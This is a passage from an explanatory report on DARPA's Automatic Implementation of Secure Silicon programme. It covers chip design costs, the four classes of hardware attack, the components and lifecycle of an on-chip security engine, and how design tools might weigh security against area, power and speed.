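# DARPA's Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS) and the cost of building security into chips

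## Why did DARPA start AISS, and how is a chip designed?

Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS) is a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Department of Defense that funds speculative technology. DARPA announced AISS in March 2019 and named two industrial teams for it in May 2020. The agency wanted design software that automatically adds security circuits to a chip while the chip is still a description on a computer, and that shows the designer how a given level of protection will affect the chip's area, power use and speed. DARPA (2019) called adding security "a manual, expensive, and cumbersome task", and most chip companies lacked the people to do it.

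The cost of such circuits now matters to AI policy too. Some proposals for governing AI through its hardware call for chips that can prove where they are or report how they are used. A chip can do that credibly only if it has protected keys, a verifiable identity and some resistance to tampering. AISS tools were meant to insert circuits that provide these features. Whether automation can make those circuits cheap depends on which steps of making a chip cost the most.

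### From architecture to silicon

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, divides a chip project into thirteen stages, many of which overlap or loop back to earlier ones. Planners first decide what the chip is for and how much power and area it may use. Architects then split it into blocks such as processors, memories and interfaces, give each block an area budget and decide how much data must flow between them. A chip that combines many such blocks is called a system on chip, or SoC.

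Engineers next describe what each block does on every tick of the chip's clock, in a language that looks much like program code. This description is called the register-transfer level, or RTL. It specifies how data moves between registers (one-bit memories) and what logic operates on the data, but not which gates will implement that logic. Most of the engineering hours in a project go into writing and checking RTL.

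Wong and colleagues estimate that only about 20–30% of the RTL in most modern SoCs is custom. The rest comes from earlier projects and outside suppliers, much of it as IP (intellectual property) blocks, which are finished, tested pieces of design that a company licenses. Arm sells processor cores, Synopsys sells memory controllers and USB interfaces, and smaller vendors sell cryptographic accelerators. Licensing costs a fraction of what a new design team would, but it also fills a chip with other people's code, which is one way a malicious circuit can get in.

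Checking the RTL is the slow part. Verification engineers simulate the design with millions of generated inputs, and for critical blocks they try to prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur. Wong and colleagues put this work at up to 70% of a project's total effort. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people on chip projects, puts it at roughly half of project time. Any security block that a team adds to a chip must be verified too.

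Software does most of the remaining work. A logic synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them, using the factory's catalogue of ready-made cells. The tool tries thousands of alternatives to find one that is fast, small and power-efficient enough. Other programs place the gates on the die, route the wires and produce the layout, the set of shapes that the factory will print on each layer. All this software is called electronic design automation (EDA), and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market.

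Logic synthesis was the precedent for AISS. Serge Leef, the DARPA programme manager who started AISS, had spent 28 years at the tool maker Mentor Graphics. In *NDIA Electronics Division Meeting with Serge Leef*, a set of slides for a defence-industry association, Leef (2021) called logic synthesis "arguably the most transformative innovation" in design tools and dated it to 1988. He wanted a similar advance one design level higher, with software that assembles a whole system from blocks and optimises security along with other goals.

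Design tools have changed a good deal since he planned the programme. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 115 systems in which agents built on language models carry out design steps, 89 of them from 2025 and 2026. All three big vendors now market such agents. Synopsys describes one that writes RTL from a plain-language specification, builds tests for the RTL and runs the verification tools. So some of the labour that AISS set out to save is probably getting cheaper anyway.

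The finished layout goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer, and runs silicon wafers through thousands of processing steps. The first chips come back after 8 to 12 weeks. Engineers then package them, test them and look for errors they did not find in simulation.

Engineers usually find faults in the first version of a chip. They can't patch its wiring as they would software, though new firmware can sometimes work around a fault. Otherwise, the designers must change the layout, order new masks and wait for new wafers. Careful teams place spare gates across the die so that a small repair needs new masks only for the metal layers. A larger repair requires another round of verification and usually a complete mask set, which costs tens of millions of dollars on an advanced manufacturing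 process. In Siemens EDA's 2026 survey, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported a first version good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. They named security problems among the causes of the extra rounds, but the survey doesn't measure how much each cause contributed.

Large budgets do not prevent this. In 2024 a design flaw in Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips lowered the yield, the share of usable chips on each wafer, and delayed shipments. *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says* (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024) quotes the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying, "It was 100% Nvidia's fault." According to heise online's *Blackwell*, the repair required a change to the chip's mask.

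A security hole can be worse than a yield problem because it may be discovered only after millions of chips are in use, and new masks help only the chips that the foundry hasn't made yet. DARPA called adding security to a finished design "nearly impossible", so it was interested in the early stages, when engineers can still change a design by editing text.

### One-off cost and unit cost

Some of this money goes out once per design and some goes out again with every chip. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for processors assembled from several dies, counts software, IP licences, design work, verification and masks as one-off design cost. Engineers call it non-recurring engineering cost, or NRE. Unit cost covers the wafers, the packaging and the testing. A design framework called *Mozart* (2025) uses the standard formula for combining the two, which in plain words is:

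cost per chip = unit cost + (one-off design cost ÷ number of chips made)

The cost per chip depends heavily on how many are made, because the masks are a one-time expense. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives the example of a proposed chip for running the small language model TinyLlama, made on an older 28-nanometre process. Its masks would cost two to three million dollars, and each chip would cost about $64 to make if yields were good.

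| Chips made | One-off cost per chip | Unit cost | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $250 | $64 | $314 |
| 100,000 | $25 | $64 | $89 |
| 1,000,000 | $2.50 | $64 | about $66 |

The masks cost four times as much as the silicon for a run of ten thousand chips, but only a small fraction as much for a run of a million. The example leaves out engineers' salaries, and advanced processes cost far more. Leef's slides include a projection that designing one chip at 5 nanometres would cost over $500 million. That is more than $50,000 a chip for a run of ten thousand, $500 for a million and $50 for ten million.

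A security block adds to both the one-off cost of designing a chip and the unit cost of making it. Designers have to choose the block, license or write it, connect it to the rest of the chip and verify the result. They do this once, but the block takes up silicon on every chip. That silicon costs slightly more than its share of the area suggests, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. *Mozart* accounts for this by dividing the cost of making a die by a yield that falls as the area grows. Better design tools cut the one-off cost directly. They can reduce the unit cost only by finding a smaller circuit that does the same job, or by showing the designer that a weaker one is enough.

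Using several identical dies in one package spreads the one-time design cost further. Many AI processors now consist of several dies joined together, some of them identical. In *NoP Generator*, a tool for planning such packages, Zhang and Shen (2026) divide the design cost of a die among all its copies. AMD's MI300X accelerator, one of the products they model, has eight identical compute dies, so making a million packages would spread that die's design cost over eight million copies.

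### Four ways to attack a chip

DARPA asked for defences against four kinds of attack. One is the side-channel attack, in which someone learns a secret from a chip's physical behaviour. A chip that is encrypting data may draw slightly more or less power depending on the bits of its key, and an attacker with a probe and enough measurements can work out the key without breaking the cipher. Attackers can also get a key from timing, electromagnetic leakage, or the scan chains that designers build in for factory testing. The University of Maryland's *$4.96M for Maryland researchers in DARPA AISS semiconductor security project* includes scan chains in its list of attacks.

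Reverse engineering recovers the design itself. An attacker might strip a chip layer by layer, photograph it and reconstruct the circuit, perhaps to copy it or look for a weakness. Leef's slides label this "knowledge extraction" and side channels "secret extraction".

Supply-chain attacks concern which chips reach the customer and where they came from. DARPA (2020) listed five: counterfeiting, recycling, re-marking, cloning and over-production. Recyclers pull worn chips off scrapped boards and sell them as new. Re-markers print a better grade on the package. Cloners make copies of a stolen design. Over-producing factories run more wafers than the customer ordered and sell the surplus. Borza (2020), in Synopsys's account *Securing Chipset Design in DARPA's AISS Program*, singled this class out as "key" for the military, which wants the best chips available and must therefore rely on an international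 chain of suppliers.

Malicious hardware, the last of the four, is circuitry added or altered to do harm. Specialists call it a hardware Trojan. It can change what the chip does, leak data or shut the chip down, and it can enter through a licensed IP block as well as at the factory.

Some lists of attacks include more than the four types AISS covers. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (2025) includes fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a running chip, for instance with a voltage spike, to cause an error the attacker can exploit. Leef's slides show fault injection under a separate DARPA project, a simulator for side-channel and fault attacks. According to the slides, AISS covers only structures on the chip itself and assumes the attacker has already got through any defences around it.

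No single circuit stops all four attacks, and the defences "vary widely in cost, complexity, and invasiveness", according to DARPA's programme web page, *AISS*. A designer therefore has to know which attacks are likely and what each defence will cost, but in 2019 few design teams could estimate either.

### Leef's diagnosis

Engineers had known about these attacks for years but mostly left chips open to them. Leef's explanation was economic. A modern chip took six to nine months to design, he said in DARPA's launch statement, and twice as long if it had to be secure. Large chip companies could hire specialists to add protection by hand to their high-volume products. Mid-size firms, start-ups and companies that design chips for their own equipment had neither the resources nor the "economic drivers" to do so, which left most chips "largely unprotected".

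The cost formula shows that security costs more per chip when a firm sells fewer chips. If security adds $5 million of engineering to a project, a firm that sells ten million chips can recover the money at 50 cents a chip, while a firm that sells fifty thousand needs another $100 on each. Leef pointed out in 2021 that a chip start-up also has to produce working silicon before it can prove its idea, which costs $20–30 million, more than investors like to risk so early. Few founders in that position will double their design time to add security that customers cannot see.

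Leef's numbers deserve some caution because the launch statement cites no study for the doubling, and six to nine months can only describe a fairly modest chip. Wong and colleagues call chip design a "multi-year relay race" and cite hundreds of millions of dollars for a new SoC. The diagnosis also combines two separate problems. Automation can help a firm that wants secure chips and cannot afford the work, but it does much less for one whose customers will not pay for security at any price.

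### The programme

DARPA called for proposals in spring 2019 under solicitation HR001119S0044. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Military researchers eye built-in trusted computing and cyber security* that the programme would receive about $75 million over 48 months, in three phases of 15, 18 and 15 months. That budget is about 15% of what Leef projected it would cost to design a single 5-nanometre chip. One technical area covered the security subsystem, and the other covered the platform around it, meaning the processor, memory and accelerators. DARPA funded the work through its Electronics Resurgence Initiative, a five-year effort worth more than $1.5 billion to strengthen American and defence electronics.

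DARPA had hoped to begin AISS around October 2019, but research started in mid-May 2020, and the agency announced the teams on 27 May. Two teams were each to develop a security engine, the separate part of the chip that manages its defences. Synopsys led one, with Arm, Boeing, the chip-monitoring firm UltraSoC, Texas A&M University, the University of California, San Diego and a cybersecurity institute at the University of Florida. Northrop Grumman led the other, with IBM, the University of Arkansas and the University of Florida. Synopsys also led the work on automatically fitting such engines into complete SoCs. A third team, led by the University of Maryland, received $4.96 million to attack what the first two built. It planned to insert Trojans, measure side channels and try to unlock protected designs.

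Leef's "ultimate goal" in DARPA's announcement was to shorten the path from architecture to security-hardened RTL from one year to one week, at much lower cost. RTL is still text, and layout, masks, manufacture and testing all come after it. Borza's account for Synopsys gives the target as a week from architecture to "security-hardened product", which cannot be right if the foundry alone needs two months or more. Goodenough wrote in *Arm Research Selected for DARPA Secure Silicon Program* that the tools should let device makers reach their goals for power, performance, area and security at lower one-off engineering cost.

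DARPA intended AISS for the people Leef had described as left out. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense, in *DARPA Seeks Secure Microchip Supply Chain*, that it was for "any organization with even a small design team", and hoped that commercial design software would offer many of its features before the four years were up. The spokesperson's example was an internet-connected sprinkler, which hardly justifies a large security block on its own but may share a network with a weapons depot. DARPA's launch statement also emphasized the Internet of Things, the billions of everyday devices with a chip and a network connection. The sample design in Leef's 2021 slides was a controller for a car's powered doors and windows.

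Makers of AI chips were not the intended customers. Leef said large firms were already paying specialists to secure their high-volume products by hand, and a company like Nvidia belongs in that group.

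## What is in an AISS security engine?

An AISS chip has two parts. The application partition does the work the customer bought the chip for and contains the main processors, memory, accelerators and interfaces. The security partition contains the security engine, a small computer with its own memory and internal bus. The main processors can send data to the engine to be encrypted or signed and get the result back, but they can't read the keys. An attacker who takes over the application software therefore doesn't automatically get the chip's secrets. Leef called the engine a root of trust, the small, protected part of a chip that must work correctly for all the chip's other security checks to work.

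DARPA described this split as novel in 2019 because most systems left out a security partition, which was complex to design and costly to integrate. High-end products were more likely to have one. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that Apple's Secure Enclave has a similar structure. The paper presents CITADEL, a security engine from the University of Florida, which had researchers on both AISS teams. CITADEL's list of threats comes from AISS, so its design gives a good idea of how such an engine works in detail. In the paper's comparison, Apple's enclave manages keys well but offers no protection against counterfeiting or reverse engineering. AISS was more original in its plan for one engine to deal with all four kinds of attack.

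### The inner perimeter

Leef divided a chip's defences into an outer and an inner perimeter. The outer perimeter includes key management and tracking systems that run on computers elsewhere. The inner perimeter consists of circuits on the chip, and AISS was to secure only this perimeter.

Designers had to assume that the outer perimeter had already failed, so an engine can't depend on a guarded factory or a secret layout. The attacker may work at the foundry, or may have bought the chip and taken it to a laboratory. Leef matched a type of on-chip defence to each attack. Reduced emissions protect against side-channel attacks, while logic encryption and obfuscation protect against reverse engineering. Authentication, provisioning and metering (counting the chips made) protect the supply chain, and run-time monitoring is meant to catch malicious hardware.

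### What each block does

The cryptographic unit does the arithmetic for encryption, hashing and digital signatures. A hash condenses a file into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and a signature proves who issued the file. CITADEL has one circuit for the standard cipher AES-256 and another for the standard hash SHA-256. Nearly every other defence uses the cryptographic unit, though it stops few attacks by itself.

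A random number generator turns electrical noise into unpredictable bits. The engine needs these for one-time values, which prevent an attacker from replaying an old message, and for new keys, which an attacker could predict if the bits were predictable.

Leef's drawings show no separate block against side-channel attacks, presumably because engineers reduce emissions through the way they build the other blocks. Raj and colleagues, for instance, suggest that a designer who expects such attacks replace ordinary key storage with a "vault" that resists side-channel reading.

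The physical unclonable function (PUF) gives each chip an identity without anyone having to write one into it. It relies on small random differences between chips made from the same masks. Some PUFs use ring oscillators, which are loops of gates whose output keeps flipping, at a slightly different speed on each chip. CITADEL uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on tiny variations in the silicon. Some cells don't settle the same way every time, so the engine corrects errors in the result, 16 bits at a time.

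A cloner can copy a PUF's layout but not its random variation, so a clone has the wrong identity, but somebody has to check that identity to catch it. University of Florida's *Hardware Metering* (2018) points out that a foundry can make extra chips without the owner's knowledge, and that the owner detects them only by getting hold of one and comparing its identifier with a database. Several vendors sell PUFs as ready-made IP blocks, according to *PUFBind* (2025), so designers don't need to invent one for each chip.

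Keys that must survive a power cut go into non-volatile memory, which an attacker with the right equipment may be able to read. A PUF can also help protect these keys. *PUFBind* describes a scheme in which the engine mixes a user's key with the PUF's response and encrypts the data with the result. Decryption requires the same response, so a thief who copies the memory also needs the original chip.

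The firewall and the run-time monitor guard against malicious or faulty IP blocks inside the chip. Basak, Bhunia and colleagues (2017), in *Security Assurance for System-on-Chip Designs With Untrusted IPs*, warn that existing tests are inadequate to catch such blocks, and that a single one can compromise the whole chip. A firewall limits the damage by controlling which blocks may communicate. It can, for example, stop a USB controller from reading the key store. The monitor watches the chip's behaviour as it runs. UltraSoC handled this part on the Synopsys team. Synopsys's security chief, Deirdre Hanford, told Land (2022), in *Advancing IC Design and Test Automation*, that UltraSoC's technology would let chips "look for signs of impending attacks". A monitor needs a reference for normal behaviour, and a Trojan that stays within the normal range could escape detection.

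Logic locking adds gates that make a circuit work correctly only when the right key is supplied. In CITADEL, a locked block starts in a set of useless states, and only one sequence of inputs leads from there to the working design. The foundry has the layout but not the sequence, which makes the design harder to reverse-engineer. Surplus chips are also worthless to a dishonest foundry as long as the owner controls the keys, though the foundry could still claim poor yield and request more keys than it needs. If every copy of a chip uses the same key, one leak unlocks them all. *PUFBind* describes a variant that ties the key to the PUF, so a key from one chip doesn't work on another.

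Raj and colleagues expect attackers to break today's PUFs and locking schemes eventually, at which point an engine that contains them will fail too. They defend the framework around these blocks, which lets designers put better ones in the next chip.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a design that its owner can later detect. It helps prove whose design a suspicious chip contains, but it doesn't prevent copying. DARPA wanted watermarks partly to check where licensed IP blocks had come from, so they are also relevant to malicious hardware.

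The "odometer" in Leef's drawings shows whether a chip has been used before. *SAP* (Sami, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which presents another University of Florida design, explains how such a sensor works. It has two ring oscillators, one built to age slowly and the other to age fast, and use slows the second one. The design house records both frequencies when the chip is new, and a wider gap later shows that a supposedly new part has already been used.

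### Three example engines

Leef's slides show three example engines whose processors use different instruction sets (the basic commands a processor can execute). One uses Arm's, another uses Synopsys's ARC, and the third uses RISC-V, an open standard that anyone may build on. All three have working memory, permanent memory for start-up code, a cryptographic unit and a connection to the main chip. Their other components differ considerably.

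| Engine | Other security blocks | Supporting blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set | None shown separately | Timers, watchdog, serial ports, control functions |
| Largest set | PUF, random number generator, logic locking, firewall, monitor, watermarking, odometer | Non-volatile memory |
| Networked | PUF, logic locking | Timers, serial port, Ethernet, a block labelled ECC |

The watchdog in the smallest set is a timer that restarts the engine if its software hangs. ECC could stand for error-correcting code, which a PUF needs, or for elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way of making signatures. The networked engine is probably the RISC-V example, because it closely resembles CITADEL, which has a RISC-V processor, a PUF, logic locking and an Ethernet link. The slide shows the engine with the largest set twice, the second time with an accelerator for public-key arithmetic in place of the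 monitor.

That substitution is an example of what Leef meant by modular. Designers can add or remove blocks, or replace the whole engine. DARPA also wanted the design tools to accept highly specialised engines for later military chips. The choice of blocks depends on the security, area, power and speed the designer asks for.

Leef also wanted owners to be able to update security policies on chips already in use. A policy is a rule that determines, for example, which blocks may read a given key or what the engine does when the monitor raises an alarm. In CITADEL these rules are part of the firmware that runs on the engine's processor, so the owner can tighten them when someone finds a new attack. An update can't add a block the designers left out or replace a locking circuit that attackers have learned to defeat.

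Sami and colleagues argue against giving the engine its own processor because it takes up too much area for small Internet of Things devices, which DARPA emphasised at the launch. Their design, SAP, replaces the processor with a state machine, a circuit that steps through a fixed set of operations. The state machine needs less silicon but is harder to reprogram than firmware. That may be acceptable for a cheap sensor, but a chip that has to stay secure for fifteen years in an aircraft probably needs the processor.

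### One chip from test to scrap

The engine's work begins before the chip leaves the factory. *End-to-End Secure SoC Lifecycle Management* (Tehranipoor, Sami and colleagues, 2021), a joint paper from Florida and Synopsys, observes that design houses lose control of their designs during manufacturing and concludes that a chip needs a security engine for its whole life. This part of AISS is older than the programme. Leef's slides included a similar sequence, which he credited to his old employer, Mentor Graphics, and dated 2017. A Mentor talk by Katsioulas, *Designing for Security in SoC-driven Supply Chains*, also describes giving chips unique identities, enrolling them in a server and tracking them through the supply chain.

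The first step, enrolment, happens at wafer test, when the chip first gets power. The chip is often with a contractor that the designer has no particular reason to trust, and a dishonest tester might copy its identity and register a counterfeit under it. CITADEL therefore relies on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that handles the chip's first contact with the outside. Raj and colleagues compare the module to a cash machine, which a criminal could destroy but, they assume, not corrupt.

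The security module gives the chip a key for encrypted communication. The engine then collects PUF responses from several blocks, one block at a time, and holds the others in reset so that they can't read what passes over the shared bus. It combines the responses and hashes them into a 256-bit identity, which it encrypts and sends to a central server. If the server already has that identity on file, it refuses the registration. Otherwise it enrolls the chip under that identity.

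This procedure does not cover a brand-new chip, which has no registered identity to prove that it is genuine. SAP uses a timed test instead. During design, engineers record how one of the chip's circuits responds to many random inputs. On the test floor, the security module sends the chip one of these inputs and times the response. A real chip gives the right response quickly, whereas a software imitation is too slow. The chip and module then agree on a secret key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive the same key even if others read their messages. An overproduced chip contains the same circuit and would also pass the timed test, so the module authorises only a fixed number of chips.

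The next step is provisioning, which *PROTECTS* (2023) defines as binding security assets to each chip during testing. The assets include the logic-locking keys and the keys for later communication. Mistakes at this stage can undo the other defences, since anyone who copies the keys can unlock cloned or surplus chips. Leef's slides also give a commercial reason for provisioning. A company can make chips to one design and decide late which product each will become, by loading different settings. This reduces the risk of unwanted stock.

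The chip then goes to the company that solders it onto a circuit board. Its built-in identity becomes the basis for the finished device's identity, and authorised parties can sign the device as genuine. In CITADEL, each move to a new lifecycle stage requires its own 256-bit key, so someone who steals a tray of chips between the test facility and the board maker can't move them to the next stage without the key.

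In normal use, the engine starts before the rest of the chip. It signals the main processor to wake the system bus, checks the chip's identity, sends the unlocking keys to the locked blocks and only then lets the main processor run applications. CITADEL verifies the hardware, but the main processor verifies its own firmware. Raj and colleagues left firmware verification out of the engine because the threats they took from AISS didn't require it there, but they say a designer could move it to the engine. That change would matter to anyone who wanted outside proof of what software a chip was running, which requires attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity, firmware or state. Goodenough listed a "fully attested device management workflow" as part of Arm's planned work for AISS.

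Once the device is in service, its owner can send it signed firmware and collect reports on failures, intrusions and suspected counterfeits. Under Leef's plan, the owner can also switch on hardware features remotely.

When the manufacturer retires a chip, CITADEL erases the chip's identity and keys but keeps a record that it has reached the end of its life, and the server also marks it as retired. A recycler can still replace the label, but the chip will not boot normally. This works only if somebody formally retires the chip. The server may still list many chips pulled from discarded boards as in use, and the odometer is a better defence for those.

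### The Asset Management Infrastructure

The central server in this account belongs to DARPA's Asset Management Infrastructure (AMI). Northrop Grumman and IBM were to develop AMI as a cloud service that holds keys, certificates, watermarks, policies and tracking data for chips throughout their lives. DARPA therefore paid for a substantial system outside the inner perimeter, even though Leef's slides limit AISS to that perimeter. Leef does concede in the slides that an engine needs some off-chip support.

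The AMI grew out of an earlier DARPA programme called SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense), in which Northrop Grumman took part. SHIELD dealt with counterfeit parts in military equipment. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) gives the example of a Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before anyone installs it, so no buyer can vouch for every owner.

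SHIELD used a "dielet", a separate chip a tenth of a millimetre on each side, which a manufacturer embeds in the package of the chip it protects. Each dielet has an AES circuit and its own 256-bit key, which the dielet's maker writes at wafer test and stores on a server. To check a part, an inspector holds a wireless reader next to it. The server sends a random challenge, the dielet encrypts it, and the server compares the response with the one that key should produce. The check takes one or two seconds, including internet delay.

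A dielet identifies the package but does not lock or monitor the main chip inside. Bernstein and colleagues already suggested building the dielet's circuit into the main chip, where it could use leftover space. An AISS engine also combines the identity with the other defences. In designs such as CITADEL, it derives the identity from a PUF, so nobody has to write it in.

IBM contributed a plan for a blockchain to the SHIELD work. A blockchain is a type of distributed ledger, in which several organisations hold copies of the same record so that no single one can change it without the others noticing. Manufacturers, shippers and assemblers would add an entry each time they made, delivered or installed a part. DARPA also wanted the AMI to use distributed-ledger technology, mainly so that the service would always be available.

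A ledger makes entries hard to alter, but it doesn't ensure that they were true when someone made them. If a corrupt test facility enrols a counterfeit, the ledger will preserve the false record. Theft of the unlocking keys is a more serious worry. CITADEL gets these keys from the AMI, so an intruder who stole them there could unlock copied chips without attacking the engine. Leef told designers to assume that an attacker had already broken through the outer perimeter, yet the engine depends on a key server inside that perimeter.

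## How do the tools weigh security against area, power and speed?

Leef called the automatic assembly and optimisation of a whole chip "system synthesis". The designer first picks a ready-made platform for one class of product, such as automotive controllers. The designer also gives the tool weights for performance, size, power and security, based on how much each matters for the product.

The tool then generates candidate architectures by changing the blocks and their settings. Because the chip has no gates yet, the tool has to estimate each candidate's power, area, speed and security (PASS). It combines the four estimates into a single score and ranks the candidates. The designer reviews the best ones and chooses one, and the tool writes its RTL.

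Security adds many settings to a chip design. *How Does EDA Form the Basis for Designing Secure Systems?* (Cron and Wang, 2020) describes how Synopsys planned to let designers raise or lower protection, for example by choosing a 128-bit or a 256-bit lock, or a watermark of 50 or 1,000 steps. Ten settings with eight options each already give more than a billion designs, and Leef expected the tools to search billions. Estimating a billion designs one at a time, at one second each, would take more than thirty years. The tools therefore need very quick estimates and a search method that skips most candidates, and they may still miss the best design. Cron and Wang describe the general problem as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

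One AISS project worked on quick estimates for chips that run neural networks. UC San Diego's *Application Domain-specific Multi-objective Optimization* describes machine-learning models trained on the measured delay and power use of different networks on different hardware. The models predict both figures for a new network without running it, which is useful when the chip doesn't exist yet and simulation is slow. The project covered power, area and speed, but not security. In 2021 Leef considered the estimators for performance and size mature, and listed power and security as work still to do.

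### The car-door controller

Leef's slides give the cost function as S(a × performance, b × size, c × power, d × security), where a, b, c and d are weights the designer chooses and S presumably stands for a sum. For his sample door and window controller, he weighted performance at 2, size at 9, power at 3 and security at 3. The low weight on performance suits a window motor, which needs little computing, and the high weight on size favors a smaller, cheaper chip.

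Leef gave no scores for actual designs, so the scores below are invented. Each is out of ten, and higher is better, so a small chip scores high on compactness. With Leef's weights, Design A's total is (2 × 8) + (9 × 9) + (3 × 9) + (3 × 2) = 130.

| Design | Performance | Compactness | Low power | Security | Total with security weight 3 | With weight 12 | With weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
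| A | 8 | 9 | 9 | 2 | **130** | 148 | 164 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 116 | **170** | 218 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 88 | 169 | **241** |

The nearly unprotected design wins with Leef's weights and stays ahead until the security weight reaches 6.5. Design B then leads up to a weight of about 12.3, and design C leads above that.

The closer the totals are, the more accurate the security scores must be. With a security weight of 3, B would lose to A even with a perfect security score of 10, which would raise B's total only to 128. With a weight of 12, B beats C by one point and would lose if its security score were 5.9 instead of 6. No existing method can estimate security that precisely.

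Leef also divided security into its four kinds of attack and, for the door controller, gave supply-chain attacks a weight of 7, reverse engineering 5, side channels 2 and malicious hardware 1. Suppose the tool takes a weighted average of four scores. B's security score of 6 could then come from scores of 8, 5, 3 and 3, in that order. If the designer removed all side-channel protection, the security score would fall only to 5.6 and B's total from 116 to 114.8, a drop of about 1%. Yet an attacker might now be able to read the chip's keys from its power consumption and use them to get past other defences.

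A weighted sum lets strength in one place make up for weakness in another, but security often doesn't work that way. Knechtel, Kavun and colleagues write in *Towards Secure Composition of Integrated Circuits and Electronic Systems* that a system's security is "subject to its weakest link". A minimum requirement handles this better. If the carmaker required a security score of at least 5, A would drop out and B would win with the original weights. A separate minimum for each kind of attack would also catch the missing side-channel protection. DARPA's 2020 announcement mentioned PASS "constraints", while Leef's slides a year later used weights. Neither explains how the two were to be combined.

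### Why security is the hard term

Engineers measure power in watts and speed in hertz, and they can read a block's area off its layout. Cron and Wang point out that security has no single unit like these. Engineers use one or more separate measures for each attack. *Quantifiable Assurance* (Ahmed, Bepary and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the University of Florida, Synopsys and Intel, collects dozens of these measures, and the table gives a few.

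| Attack | One measure of resistance | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Piracy of a locked design | Time a solver needs to find the key | Seconds |
| Power side channel | Power recordings needed to find the key | Number of recordings |
| Malicious hardware | Share of the design's code that functional tests exercise | Per cent |
| Cloning | Difference between two chips' PUF responses | Per cent of bits, ideally 50 |

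Some of these measures have a good theory behind them. The number of power recordings an attacker needs is proportional to 1 ÷ (SNR × ρ²), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and ρ is the correlation between the attacker's model of the chip's power use and the real signal. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio therefore doubles the number of recordings needed. But to combine the measures into a single security score, a designer must also decide whether 10,000 extra recordings are worth more than an extra hour of solver time, and the formula doesn't help with that decision.

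Money could serve as a common unit. A designer could multiply the probability of a successful attack by the loss it would cause, and compare the result with the cost of the defence. Cron and Wang want something like this, with numbers for both the risk and the cost of protection. The probability is hard to estimate because past failure rates are little help in predicting what an attacker will do. Knechtel and colleagues note that a reliability engineer can ignore a fault that almost never happens by chance, whereas an attacker may work hard to cause exactly that fault.

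Knechtel and colleagues also expect some security measures to behave like step functions. A designer must commit a certain amount of resources to reach a level of protection, and adding slightly more doesn't improve it. Area and power change much more smoothly. In a weighted sum, every extra security point counts the same, so someone who knows where the steps are has to build them into the scores.

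### Estimating and measuring security

Ahmed and colleagues distinguish two ways of getting a security figure. Measurement means attacking the design, in simulation or emulation, and recording how long it resists. Estimation means predicting the result from a model of the design without carrying out the attack. Estimation is faster but less accurate. A tool that ranks billions of candidates only has time to estimate, though it could measure the few designs at the top of the list.

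The paper's main argument is that a block's security changes once the block sits on a chip with others. When an encryption circuit is tested alone, an attacker can cleanly record its power use. On a finished chip, several blocks usually share a power supply, so the attacker records their combined power use. The encryption circuit may then need less protection than the test suggested, which would save area and power. Ahmed and colleagues tried to quantify such effects in two case studies.

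The first concerned piracy of designs protected by logic locking. The standard way to find the key is the SAT attack, named after the Boolean satisfiability problem that its software solves. The attacker needs the locked netlist and a working chip bought on the open market. The software searches for an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker feeds this input to the working chip, notes the correct output and rules out every key that would give a different one. These steps repeat until no such input remains, and any key not ruled out by then will unlock the design.

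Most circuits also have registers, whose contents the attacker has to set and read. The scan chains used for factory testing make this possible. Many chips compress the test data to save time, but the compression circuits make it harder to load exact values or read them back. To test how much this slows the attack, Ahmed and colleagues locked ten benchmark circuits of 212 to 5,628 gates with randomly placed key gates and ran 146 attacks with different key lengths and compression ratios.

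Finding the key of the circuit k2 took about 1 second without compression and about 15 seconds at a compression ratio of 16. For another circuit, c499, the time rose from 1 second to 17, though it was slightly shorter at a ratio of 8 than at 4. The surrounding chip therefore made a large relative difference, but 17 seconds is still no protection. These were small circuits with an old and weak form of locking, and the paper doesn't show that finding the key of a strong lock would take longer by the same factor.

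The researchers built an estimator from the measurements by fitting a quadratic curve to each of 20 selected data sets. For a new circuit, the estimator uses the curve of the data set that matches it most closely in key length and numbers of gates, inputs, outputs and registers. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which compares proportions and ignores size, so a circuit counts as a perfect match for one twice as large in every respect. Ahmed and colleagues concede that this matching doesn't reliably pick the right curve, and suggest machine learning instead. The paper reports no error rate for predictions on new circuits. An AISS tool might also lack the compression ratio, because it must choose a design at RTL and engineers usually add the test circuits later.

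In the second case study, the researchers estimated how much an encryption circuit reveals through its power use. They simulated a circuit for the AES cipher with two keys that differ in every bit, and encrypted 1,000 random messages with each. They counted how many signals switched in each clock cycle, as a stand-in for power. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of counts, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A divergence of zero means the switching reveals nothing about which of the two keys the chip is using.

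The quick estimate matched each of the other blocks on the chip to one of two dozen circuits simulated beforehand and added that circuit's switching as noise, instead of simulating the block itself. The table shows the estimated divergence for three versions of AES, where lower values are safer.

| AES circuit | Alone | With 2 other blocks | With 4 | With 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-LUT (lookup tables) | 0.3125 | 0.2353 | 0.2012 | 0.1174 |
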